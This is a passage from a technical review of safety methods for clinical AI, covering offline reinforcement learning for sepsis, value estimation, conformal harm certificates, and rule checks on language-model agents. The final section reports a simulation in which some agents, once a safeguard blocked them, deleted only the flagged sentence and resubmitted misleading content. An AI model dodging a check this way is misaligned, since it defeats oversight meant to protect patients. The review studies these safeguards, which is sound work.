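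Their main measure of quality also favours low doses. They take equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, rank them by how closely the policy's dose matches the clinician's, and report the share of survivors in the closer half. Random ranking would give 50%. The learned constraint scored 65.2% for vasopressors, but the policy that never gave a vasopressor scored 59.9%. Patients who received little or no vasopressor were probably less ill, so a policy can match many survivors by recommending very little of the drug.

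A learned constraint can show that a proposed treatment differs from recorded practice, but not that it is contraindicated, because the method assumes that clinicians' recorded decisions are safe and the generated treatment courses are unsafe. If staff routinely overlooked a group of patients, the learned penalty for leaving them untreated would be low. The penalty also rose with lactate and the severity of organ failure, so it partly reflects how ill the patient is. Clinicians could use it to find unusual decisions worth reviewing, but they would still have to write the clinical rule themselves.

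### Checking a policy exactly

Researchers can check how a treatment policy behaves in a mathematical model of patients. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this with a model built from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The model groups their conditions into 716 clinical states and gives the probability of each next state under each of 25 treatments. The program COOL-MC calculates exact probabilities from such a model.

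Once a policy fixes the treatment in every state, only chance determines what happens next. In a simplified example from the paper, one treatment leads directly to survival 30% of the time and otherwise to a second state, from which 80% of patients survive. The survival probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. COOL-MC does the same kind of calculation for the full model. It can also calculate probabilities that depend on the path, such as the probability that a patient survives without ever having severe organ dysfunction.

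In this model, the best possible policy has a survival probability of 87.51% and the worst 63.3%. Under every policy, the probability of reaching a low-pressure state is at least 52.7%. Gross trained a neural network that achieved the maximum survival probability, then tested which patient features influenced its decisions. The fluid dose over the previous four hours was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. The network may have learned to base each dose largely on the last one, a dependence that the survival probability alone doesn't reveal and that would be risky if the last dose was a mistake.

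A hospital could use the same program to find how often a policy would withhold a vasopressor from patients with low blood pressure. But Gross trained the policy with a filter that replaced any action that did not maximise survival in the model, so "safe" actions were those that were optimal in the model, whether or not a clinical guideline permitted them.

The calculated probabilities are exact for the model but not for real patients. With 716 states and 25 actions, the model needs about 17,900 sets of probabilities, many of which probably depend on few cases. Lucky results from rare treatments could therefore inflate the 87.51%, just as they inflate values in Q-learning. Gross acknowledges that the grouped states lose clinical detail, that the records date from 2001 to 2012, and that the method cannot directly handle policies that depend on the patient's history. The benchmark's creators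 warn against using it to guide medical practice.

### An imitator that treated sicker patients less

A policy can also learn to withhold treatment when a patient needs more. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested for this by changing measurements in patient records and observing how the recommended doses changed. They compared two models trained on MIMIC-III, each of which used six four-hour steps of a patient's history to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor.

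The first, MedDT, imitated clinicians and could use their previous doses as inputs. HCT-RL, which had no access to previous doses, combined imitation with estimated values and a conservative penalty on unfamiliar actions. MedDT was better by the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was 65.29, compared with 63.43.

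The audit consisted of three tests:

| Change to the records | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine | Average change in doses of 0.060 | Average change in doses of 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Treatment rose steadily by about 10% |
| Pressure lowered alone, then with rising heart rate and lactate | Nearly the same increase in vasopressor dose both times | Larger increase when all three worsened |

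The lactate result is the most worrying. Under the guidelines, rising lactate is a reason to intensify resuscitation, but MedDT recommended less treatment. Ren and Liao attribute this to the records of patients whose treatment was withdrawn near the end of life. These patients often had very high lactate while their doses were falling, and the training data did not include the reason for the reduction. A model that imitates the records could therefore learn to reduce treatment as lactate rises. Ren and Liao call this copying of harmful patterns "toxic mimicry".

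They also applied the trained models to MIMIC-IV without retraining them. MedDT was again more sensitive to noise in creatinine, with an average change of 0.062 compared with 0.003. MedDT recommended less vasopressor when blood pressure, heart rate and lactate all worsened than when only blood pressure fell. They did not report the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

The explanation about withdrawn care is plausible, but the audit does not test it. Researchers could test it directly by using clinical notes to identify patients receiving comfort care, retraining MedDT without them, and checking whether its response to lactate changed. The result could also have other causes, because the audit changes lactate while leaving every other measurement the same. Real patients with extreme lactate usually have other abnormal results, and staff would normally have adjusted their earlier doses. MedDT may have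 responded badly to combinations that were missing from its training data.

The lowest lactate level in the test was two standard deviations below average. Lactate cannot be negative, and a few very high values raise its standard deviation, so this level may be impossible in a real patient. Both percentage changes use the treatment at that level as their baseline.

The lactate test also combines the two doses into one number, √(fluid² + vasopressor²), which can fall even when the vasopressor dose rises. For example, on an arbitrary scale, a change from 3 units of fluid and no vasopressor to 2 units of each lowers the number from 3 to 2.83. The test therefore cannot establish the claim in the paper's abstract that MedDT reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose.

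Some sensitivity to creatinine may be appropriate when a model chooses fluids and vasopressors, because high creatinine is one of the conditions for requiring treatment in Yang and colleagues' kidney rule. The creatinine test, however, is based on the assumption that a good model should largely ignore creatinine when making these choices.

Ren and Liao trained each model five times with different random starting points. The creatinine figures in the table are averages over those runs, but the lactate and pressure tests used only each model's run with the lowest validation error. Other runs might have responded differently, and Ren and Liao acknowledge that this variation needs study.

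The comparison also cannot show which part of HCT-RL produced its better responses, because the models differ in several ways. Ren and Liao emphasise that HCT-RL does not use previous doses, but its imitation loss also gives errors 21 times as much weight when the patient was receiving treatment. That weighting alone could make HCT-RL less likely to copy the withdrawal of care.

Despite these weaknesses, the audit clearly shows that close imitation and a good value estimate are not enough, since one trained model had both and still responded to rising lactate in the wrong direction. The test requires few resources and no outcome data, and it could reveal the same problem in other policies. Its results would be more convincing if researchers varied related measurements together, reported the two doses separately and tested every training run.

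### What value estimates can show without a trial

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a policy their clinicians did not follow. Fitted Q-evaluation, which produced the values for Liang and colleagues' policies and for the two audited models, adapts the Q-learning formula by replacing the best next action with the one the policy would choose. When few similar patients received that treatment, the estimate depends on the network's extrapolation.

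Importance weighting relies more directly on recorded outcomes. It gives each patient a weight,

w = product over all decisions of (policy's probability of the recorded action / clinicians' probability of it),

and then takes a weighted average of the outcomes. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 at each of 18 decisions and clinicians gave it 0.3, the patient's weight is 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of zero even once, the weight is zero. A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate, unless researchers limit the weights.

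The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², can be much smaller than the number of patients in the test set. Sun and Tang's test set had about 2,760 ICU stays, but the effective sample size for one policy with four-hour steps was 162. At the overall death rate of 5.9%, a group of that size would include about ten deaths. The policy's estimated survival score was 94.9 out of 100. Its 95% confidence interval, 92.5 to 96.7, included the clinicians' score of 94.1, so the difference could be due to chance. Another policy scored 96.9 with an effective sample size of 2.2.

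Estimators can also disagree sharply about the same policy. Fang and colleagues' constrained policy ranked first of ten policies by importance weighting but last by a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weighting with a model of outcomes. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between estimators as stronger evidence because the methods tend to fail in different ways. This is reasonable, but estimators that use the same records can share a bias.

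When patient records omit the reasons for treatment decisions, estimates of treatment effects can be biased in either direction. Confounding by indication exaggerates the apparent harm of high vasopressor doses, and the withdrawal of care from dying patients does the same for withholding treatment. A larger database or a second estimator would not correct these biases unless the records included the reasons for the decisions.

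Estimates of a policy's value can be checked against known death rates. Pei and colleagues report an estimated value 0.214 higher for their system than for clinicians (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). On their scale, survival counts as +1 and death as −1, so preventing a death adds 2. Ignoring discounting, a gain of 0.214 means about 10.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Mortality in their test group was 15.2%, so the system would have to prevent about 70% of deaths by changing only fluids and vasopressors. In the CLOVERS trial, changing the balance between the two made no significant difference to deaths.

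The same check casts doubt on the values in Liang and colleagues' table. Mortality in their MIMIC-III group was 13.2%. With a discount of 0.99 over at most 18 steps, the clinicians' actual average reward should be at least 0.59, unless the test patients died at a higher rate than the whole group. The estimate was 0.528 (confidence interval 0.520 to 0.536). This apparent error is several times the 0.009 to 0.017 by which the guideline constraint seemed to lower the reward, so the constraint's true effect remains uncertain.

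Dividing records into four-hour intervals introduces further errors. If a patient's pressure falls at 1:00 and a nurse starts norepinephrine at 1:10, both events fall in the same interval. Researchers commonly pair each treatment with measurements from the previous interval, so the nurse appears to have treated a patient with normal pressure, whose pressure then fell. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked for this problem in MIMIC-IV patients receiving insulin. They found the apparent order reversed in more than 70% of the cases in which an abnormal glucose reading prompted a change in dose.

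They then trained policies on data from a diabetes simulator, where they could compare estimated values with actual results. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions supplied the training data. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on data divided into two-hour or four-hour intervals predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate. The simulator is much simpler than intensive care, and the time between decisions was random rather than dependent on the patient's condition, so the size of the error may differ in sepsis.

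Value estimates are therefore most useful for screening. They can identify a policy that looks worse than current care, and a low effective sample size can show that the records contain too little evidence to judge it. A high estimate can justify further study, but it cannot establish that patients would benefit. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Only three had tested a policy in a prospective trial on people, two used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

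Liang and colleagues suggest an intermediate step called shadow mode, in which the system records its recommendations for current patients while clinicians treat them as usual. A hospital could count the recommendations that breach guidelines and ask clinicians to review disagreements without exposing patients to the policy's choices. But when clinicians choose a different treatment, shadow mode cannot show whether the recommended one would have worked better. That requires a trial in which doctors receive the recommendations for some patients but not others.

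## How many cases it takes to certify a low rate of harmful actions

Before starting such a trial, a hospital will want evidence that the system rarely recommends a dangerous action. A short run without mistakes is weak evidence, because a system that makes a serious mistake in 5% of severe cases still has a 12% chance of making none in 42 severe cases. The hospital can use statistical methods to calculate how many cases it needs, but the number depends on what it wants to prove.

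### Obeying a rule, avoiding harm and listing the diagnosis

A developer might claim that a system never breaks a written rule, that few severe cases receive a harmful action, or that its list of possible diagnoses usually includes the right one. None of these claims implies either of the others:

| Patient and output | Obeys the rule | Avoids harm | Lists the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock, pressure of 66, rising lactate. Lists septic shock and dehydration; recommends waiting | Yes | No | Yes |
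| Melanoma. Lists only squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer; recommends urgent referral | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pneumonia, with a mistaken penicillin allergy on file. Lists pneumonia; recommends penicillin | No | Yes | Yes |

In the sepsis example, the rule requires treatment only below 65, so waiting doesn't violate it. The melanoma patient gets the right care because both cancers need urgent referral.

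An output filter can guarantee that a system obeys a rule, without test patients. The other two claims are about how often something happens, so they require a sample of real cases, not artificial points like those in Yang and colleagues' 2020 test.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a model's probabilities into a list, or prediction set, that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the most common version in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

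1. Set aside n calibration patients whom the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.10, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The earlier patient had probabilities of 0.50 for no action, 0.30 for fluids, 0.15 for a vasopressor and 0.05 for both, so the list leaves out only the combination.

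If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the true label. This probability is called coverage. The argument works for any model, but a poor model needs long lists to reach 90%.

In this example, the "true label" is the action that staff took. Staff often chose "no action", so the list includes it even though the rule forbids it.

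Like accuracy, coverage is an average over all patients and can hide failures in a small group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths among intensive care patients at 82 hospitals. For one model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Deaths made up less than 11% of the total. Calibrating by risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then listed both survival and death for 63.7% of patients.

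### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors other than a missing label. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the set grows. The program chooses the smallest sets for which

(total loss on the n calibration patients + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient.

Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this to predicted drug sets from MIMIC-IV in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*. For each drug class a patient received, they measure the distance in the World Health Organization's classification to the nearest predicted class. With a limit of 0.25, the average loss on test patients was 0.244, and the sets contained about 16 classes each.

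The limit applies to mismatch with the prescription, which is a poor measure of harm. Predicting low-dose aspirin instead of warfarin has a loss of only 0.25, although aspirin can be a poor substitute for a patient who needs warfarin to prevent a stroke. Extra drugs add nothing to the loss, so a set containing every drug class would have a loss of zero even though it includes every dangerous combination.

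The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on random samples of 100 patients, the loss on the test patients exceeded the limit for 28% of the samples.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee, that the chosen setting meets its limit with a probability of, for example, 95%. The developer first assumes that each setting is too risky, and accepts it only if the calibration results would be very unlikely if that were true. If the developer tests many settings, one may pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% error probability among all the tests. In fixed-sequence testing, the developer instead orders the settings in advance, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure.

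### A penalty for harmful actions

In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) apply tests of this kind to clinical actions. They start with a trained image classifier and leave it unchanged. Clinicians decide which diagnoses are severe, which actions are harmful in severe cases, and how large a penalty each action carries for each diagnosis. For skin lesions, the severe diagnoses are melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and the harmful action is routine follow-up. The harm rate is the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, so including many harmless moles doesn't lower it.

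Each candidate policy chooses a set of possible diagnoses, S, and then an action for that set. It picks the set with the lowest value of

ρ(S) − β p(S) + γ p(severe) h(S).

Here p(S) is the total probability of the diagnoses in the set, and p(severe) is the probability that the case is severe. h(S) is 1 if the set leads to a harmful action and 0 otherwise. ρ(S) is the loss from the best action under pessimistic assumptions, calculated as that action's highest loss for any diagnosis in the set plus 5% of any additional loss for a diagnosis outside it. A larger β favours sets that probably contain the diagnosis, and a larger γ discourages harmful actions when the case may be severe.

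Suppose, as a simplification, that a lesion must be either an ordinary mole (80%) or melanoma (20%). These are the values with Li and Yu's costs and the β of 11.93 and γ of 1.778 from one of their skin policies:

| Set | Best action | ρ(S) | Value without penalty | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | Routine follow-up | 0.5 | −9.04 | −8.69 |
| Melanoma | Urgent specialist care | 0.3 | −2.09 | −2.09 |
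| Both | Biopsy | 3.0 | −8.93 | −8.93 |

Without the penalty, the policy lists only a mole and recommends routine follow-up. With it, the policy lists both diagnoses and recommends a biopsy.

Varying β and γ produced between 126 and 2,394 candidate policies per dataset. Li and Yu split the calibration data into three parts, using one to build the candidates, one to test coverage and one to test the harm rate. The split is necessary because a policy chosen for its results on one group of patients will look safer on that group than on new patients.

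If at least one policy passes both tests, Li and Yu certify the one with the lowest average cost. If none passes, they report a policy with its observed results but no guarantee. They also test each severe diagnosis separately and make no claim about any that fails, even when the policy as a whole is certified.

### The number of severe cases

The smallest useful sample is one in which the policy makes no harmful recommendation at all. If the true harm rate is δ, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent severe cases is (1 − δ)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of δ or higher with an error probability of η, this chance must be at most η:

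(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ η, so n ≥ ln(η) / ln(1 − δ).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − δ) is negative. For a single test with η = 0.05, a limit of 5% on the rate of harmful actions requires 59 cases, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

Li and Yu ran many tests, so they needed a much smaller η. For skin lesions, they ran four tests on each of 336 policies (coverage, the overall harm rate, and the harm rate for each of the two cancers). This gives η = 0.05 / 1,344, or about 0.000037.

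| | η | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.05 | 59 | 299 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.000037 | 199 | 1,015 | 344 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0000042 | 242 | 1,233 | 366 |
| Retinal images | 0.000099 | 180 | 918 | 65 |

Testing ten times as many policies adds only about 229 cases at the 1% limit, because the number of cases, n, depends on the logarithm of η. Halving the limit, δ, roughly doubles n.

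These figures are minimums. With a single test, one error raises the requirement from 59 cases to 93, or from 299 to 473. Even a policy with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-case test, which allows no errors.

If only 5% of patients have severe cases, a hospital has to examine about 6,000 patients to find 299 of them. Repeated measurements from one patient don't add to this count, because the formula requires independent cases. A total of 300 hours of data from 30 patients is much weaker evidence than one hour from each of 300 patients.

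### What Li and Yu could certify

The penalty reduced harm most on a set of chest X-rays that includes COVID-19 cases. A case counts as severe if it has any of three abnormal labels, and the harmful action is to do nothing. Averaged over ten splits of the calibration data, the harmful action was chosen in 4.68% of severe cases with an earlier method that has no penalty, and in 0.54% with the penalty. The modelled loss, which is the average loss under the clinicians' table, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. The table assigns a loss of 6 to 8 to any action on a normal X-ray, so much of the increase probably came from unnecessary tests and treatment.

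A simpler policy that never chose a harmful action had a loss of 2.935 on the X-rays, so the new method avoided most of the harm with a much lower loss. On skin lesions, the simpler policy was better on both measures, with no harmful actions and a loss of 1.249, compared with a harm rate of 0.66% and a loss of 1.530 for the new method. The simpler policy also had a lower loss on retinal images, where neither chose a harmful action.

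Li and Yu certified policies for X-rays and skin lesions at a limit of 5%, but none at 1%. The certified skin policy had γ = 0, so it passed without the penalty.

Its certificate also did not extend to both cancers. With 302 melanoma cases, the upper bound on the harm rate was just under 5%. For squamous cell carcinoma there were only 42 cases, and although the policy made no errors on them, the upper bound was

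1 − η^(1/42) = 21.6%.

Even with a single test, the bound would have been 6.9%. Finding 199 cases of this cancer at the same frequency would take about 24,000 calibration images, and the study had 5,066.

The retinal results show more clearly how testing many policies raises the upper bound on the harm rate. The selected policy made no errors in 65 severe cases, but the corrected upper bound was 13.2%. If Li and Yu had fixed one policy in advance and tested only its overall harm rate, the bound would have been 4.5%. On the X-rays, running fewer tests would not have been enough to support the 1% claim, because the selected policy made two errors in 366 severe cases, which gives an upper bound of about 1.7% even with a single test.

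### Defining harm in patient records

Li and Yu used images with a known diagnosis and counted an action as harmful if it met the clinicians' definitions of harm. Their results concern single decisions and include no patient outcomes. A treatment record shows what staff did and what happened afterwards, but it has no label for harm, so researchers using these records have often controlled something easier to measure.

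*THCM-CAL*, by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), uses conformal prediction to list the diagnosis codes for a patient's next admission. The method can provide coverage of diagnoses, but it does not recommend treatments.

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. It limits the expected share of recommendations with a high uncertainty score, which measures how much two parts of the model disagree. A treatment that both parts wrongly favour has a low score and counts as reliable, but the paper describes the guarantee as a limit on incorrect recommendations.

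*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) predicts harm directly and blocks steps in a patient's care where the predicted probability is too high. It sets the threshold so that a chosen share of calibration steps, such as 90%, fall below it. The program would then block about 10% of steps whether harm followed 1% of all steps or 30%. The threshold therefore controls how often the program blocks a step but leaves the rate of harm among the steps it allows unknown.

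Jin and Egami (2026) give harm a causal definition in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. They require

P(the policy treats the patient and Y(1) < Y(0)) ≤ α.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. If a treated patient survived, the treatment did not cause a death, but a treated patient who died might have died anyway. The method uses this partial evidence to decide whom to treat. In a randomised experiment, it can keep the harm rate below α even if its model of outcomes is wrong. With ordinary hospital records, it also needs data on why patients were treated, which are often missing.

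Under this definition of harm, no treatment is the safe default, so a policy that treated nobody would have a harm rate of zero. But for a patient with a pressure of 58, the main danger is leaving it untreated. To measure this harm, a hospital would have to make standard treatment the default and count the patients who do worse because the policy withholds it.

A more practical option is for clinicians to define harmful actions in advance and review the system's recommendations for a sample of severely ill patients. This avoids treating the recorded action as correct. The certificate would put an upper bound on how often the system recommends actions the reviewers consider harmful, so its usefulness would depend on their judgement.

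### When new patients differ from the calibration sample

All these guarantees assume that new patients resemble those in the calibration sample. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested what happens when they do not, using five models trained to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India. The models' prediction sets had a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on other patients from the same dataset, but only 21% to 25% on 97 patients from Boston.

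This was an extreme test because the disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but 23.7% of those in Boston, and seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston data. One model listed exactly one answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same accuracy as diagnosing everyone with the disease.

Smaller differences between hospitals also matter. A new hospital may have more patients for whom the model's predictions are less accurate, or the model may make different errors on the same kind of patient. Calibrating each group of patients separately helps when the mix of patients changes, but it can't correct for new errors within a group.

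You et al. grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, and calibrated each group separately. When they pooled patients from all the test hospitals, the average coverage of the worse group moved closer to 90% for all three of their models. When they examined each hospital separately, the improvement was smaller for every model, and one model got slightly worse, possibly by chance. Pooling can hide such problems because errors in opposite directions cancel. Coverage of 84% at one hospital and 96% at another averages 90% if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients.

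The usual remedy is to recalibrate on local patients. Li and Yu did this for a retinal image classifier trained on a different dataset, so they had only 65 severe cases for the harm test. A hospital that treats 100 suitable severe patients a year would need three years to collect 299, and its patients and treatment guidelines could change in that time. After one year without a harmful recommendation, a single test could support an upper limit on the harm rate of about 3% at best.

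## Rule checks on language-model agents that propose clinical actions

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list, such as four treatments for low blood pressure or 151 drugs. A language-model agent has no such list. It is a program in which a language model reads a patient's record, looks up information with other software, and writes a recommendation or sends an order.

A language-model agent can output any text, so an engineer can't set the probability of a forbidden action to zero, as a mask does. "Start norepinephrine", "start Levophed" (a brand name for the same drug) and "begin pressors" can all describe one action, and a rule has to detect that action to block it. This is easier when the agent places orders through software calls, which have separate fields for the patient, drug and dose. But a call with the wrong drug code looks like a valid order for a different drug.

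An agent takes several steps to finish a task, and any of them can be wrong. If it orders potassium without first looking up the patient's potassium level, it has skipped a safety check, even if the order happens to be correct.

### From proposal to revision

Most rule checks for these agents have a similar design. Suppose an agent wants to give amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy:

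1. The language model proposes amoxicillin.
2. A program translates the name into a standard code, which places amoxicillin among the penicillins.
3. A fixed rule compares the code with the patient's data and finds the allergy.
4. The program blocks the order and tells the model why.
5. The model proposes another antibiotic, and the check starts again. After a set number of failures, the case goes to a clinician.

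The third step always gives the same result for the same inputs, but those inputs may be wrong. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose checking every action of a clinical agent, including lookups, before it runs, though they have not built such a system. The whole design depends on correct medical codes, which they warn that leading language models often get wrong.

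The designer also has to decide whether to allow or block actions that no rule covers. Allowing them lets unforeseen dangers through, while blocking them stops many harmless actions. The kidney rule raises the same choice when a patient has no creatinine result. Existing systems differ in which option they choose.

### SafeRx-Agent

*SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts patients' drugs from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV records. The system converts each record into text and gives it to several copies of a language model, each with instructions for one specialty, such as cardiology. The copies propose drug classes, and a further step merges their lists and removes poorly supported drugs.

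A program then looks up every pair of drugs in a table of interactions from TWOSIDES, and every drug-diagnosis pair in a table of contraindications from US drug labels. The lookup is deterministic, but a language model decides whether to remove each flagged drug, and its instructions favour keeping drugs the patient already took. The check is therefore a soft constraint, even for contraindications.

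The system uses drug codes one level more detailed than those in most earlier studies. At this level, warfarin and low-dose aspirin have different codes, so a program can check them as a pair. The extra detail also reduces false alarms. When Wang and colleagues scored the real MIMIC-IV prescriptions with the coarser codes, the interaction score rose from 30.1% to 64.0%.

For each patient, that score is

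min(flagged pairs in the predicted set / all pairs in the real prescription, 1),

and the study reports the average. It differs from the DDI rate, which divides by the number of predicted pairs. One table caption describes the score as the share of patients with at least one interaction, which contradicts this formula. The contraindication score has a similar form, with drug-diagnosis pairs in place of drug pairs. These are the results on MIMIC-IV, without and with the check:

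| Language model | Interaction score | Contraindication score | Drugs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% → 28.2% | 0.78% → 0.28% | 8.7 → 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% → 79.8% | 0.76% → 0.30% | 15.8 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.6% → 35.9% | 0.44% → 0.37% | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 66.8% → 37.0% | 0.86% → 0.30% | 9.7 → 6.8 |
| Real prescriptions | 30.1% | 0.43% | 9.2 |

The check lowered every score, but removing drugs at random would also lower them. With GPT-5.2, the average set shrank from 8.7 drugs to 6.2, which cuts the possible pairs from about 34 to 16. The interaction score also fell by about half, so the check may have done little better than chance at finding interacting pairs.

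The evidence on contraindications is stronger. With GPT-5.2, the check reduced the number of proposed drugs by 29% and the contraindication score by 64%. The removals also fitted the records fairly well, since roughly a quarter of the removed drugs were in the patient's real prescription, compared with about 45% of all drugs proposed before the check.

The scores count any pair missing from the tables as safe. The contraindication table covers 400 of the 840 drug classes at this level of detail, so drugs in the other 440 are never flagged as contraindicated. On MIMIC-III, the contraindication score fell to exactly zero with three of the four language models, which means only that none of the remaining drugs matched a table entry for the patient.

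### Sending the reason back, or overruling the model

*CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the full cycle of rejection and revision to acupuncture rather than drugs. The system has more than 1,200 rules, such as a traditional prohibition on needling Hegu, a point on the hand, during pregnancy. When a proposal breaks a rule, the program identifies the rule and prompts the language model to revise the proposal. After five failed attempts, it requests human confirmation instead.

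In 1,000 test cases, the original language model broke a rule in 30.0%, and a version trained on acupuncture cases broke one in 4.0%. With the rule check, the trained version corrected all 40 of its violations without using the human fallback, which reduced its violation rate to zero.

The count of zero violations was guaranteed, because the same rules blocked the proposals and scored the results, and the system could release only a proposal that passed or a request for help. The model always found a permitted alternative, which is more informative, though this doesn't show that the new points suited the patients. The rule base also included every medical term in the test cases, but a hospital can't expect it to include every term in its own notes.

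EndoGov, the system for assigning endometrial cancer risk groups, gives the language model less control. It has 12 rules, and when one of the seven hard rules applies, the program assigns the risk group itself. Replacing the language model did not change how often the final answer broke these rules. Among the 224 patients to whom a hard rule applied, Dai and colleagues reported a violation rate of 0.93% for EndoGov and 6.4% to 7.8% for three neural networks without the rules.

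The system sometimes missed the finding that should trigger a rule. It did so in 11 of 212 patients with a decisive molecular finding, but still placed six of the 11 in the right group by other reasoning, leaving five errors (2.4%). In a second dataset of 95 patients, all 15 errors were among the 20 patients whose tumour type the system had identified incorrectly.

### The Charité simulation

In October 2026, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues) tested six agents on radiology documentation rather than prescribing. The agents ran in a simulated record system at the Charité hospital in Berlin, and all the patients were invented. Two agents used commercial models, GPT-6.1-Sol from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic. The other four used models with public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3.

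Each agent had to record whether staff had communicated a finding, draft the radiology part of a case for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and update the status of a recommended follow-up. Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. None of these statements gave the agent an instruction, so the test did not cover deliberate attacks.

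Every agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, which makes 1,638 runs, or episodes:

- **Permissions only:** standard system checks, such as whether the agent may write to that record.
- **Rules:** the same checks and 11 fixed rules. For example, a cited report must be the current version and belong to the right examination, and a claimed conversation must appear in the record.
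- **Rules and checker:** all of the above and a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that compares each proposed entry with the source documents.

When a safeguard blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice. A separate program compared the final entries with answers set by three radiologists. The program counted an error as high-severity if the error could immediately affect care, for example by naming the wrong side or falsely ruling out a disease.

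| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error | Change from the row above, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Rules | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Rules and checker | 13.2% | −3.5 (−6.3 to −0.7) |

The interval for the rules is consistent with no effect, but a second analysis of the same data gave an odds ratio of 0.79 (0.65 to 0.96), which suggests a small benefit. The two safeguards together reduced the error rate by 6.2 percentage points, or about a third. These results are averages over six agents, and Eminovic and colleagues treat them as exploratory because the results for each agent alone were too imprecise to show a benefit.

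The choice of agent made a larger difference. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. A Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage, although the radiologists revised every case.

### Unnecessary blocks

The rules alone blocked 196 actions, of which 125 (64%) were correct according to the radiologists' answers. With the checker added, the safeguards blocked 595 actions, of which 404 (68%) were correct.

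One rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks in the rules-only condition. It rejected any claim about a task's status that no other rule could verify.

Each level of protection had 546 episodes, so the rules' reduction of 2.8 percentage points means about 15 fewer episodes with a high-severity error. The rules blocked roughly eight correct actions for each such episode they prevented, and the rules and checker together blocked roughly 12.

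Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. In some of these episodes, the agent deleted only the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

Neither safeguard measurably reduced task success, mainly because the agents could revise blocked actions. But some agents still lost work because of unnecessary blocks. In the collapsed-lung case, the safeguards blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, all unnecessarily. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but it never saved the summary.

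### Why the rules caught so few errors

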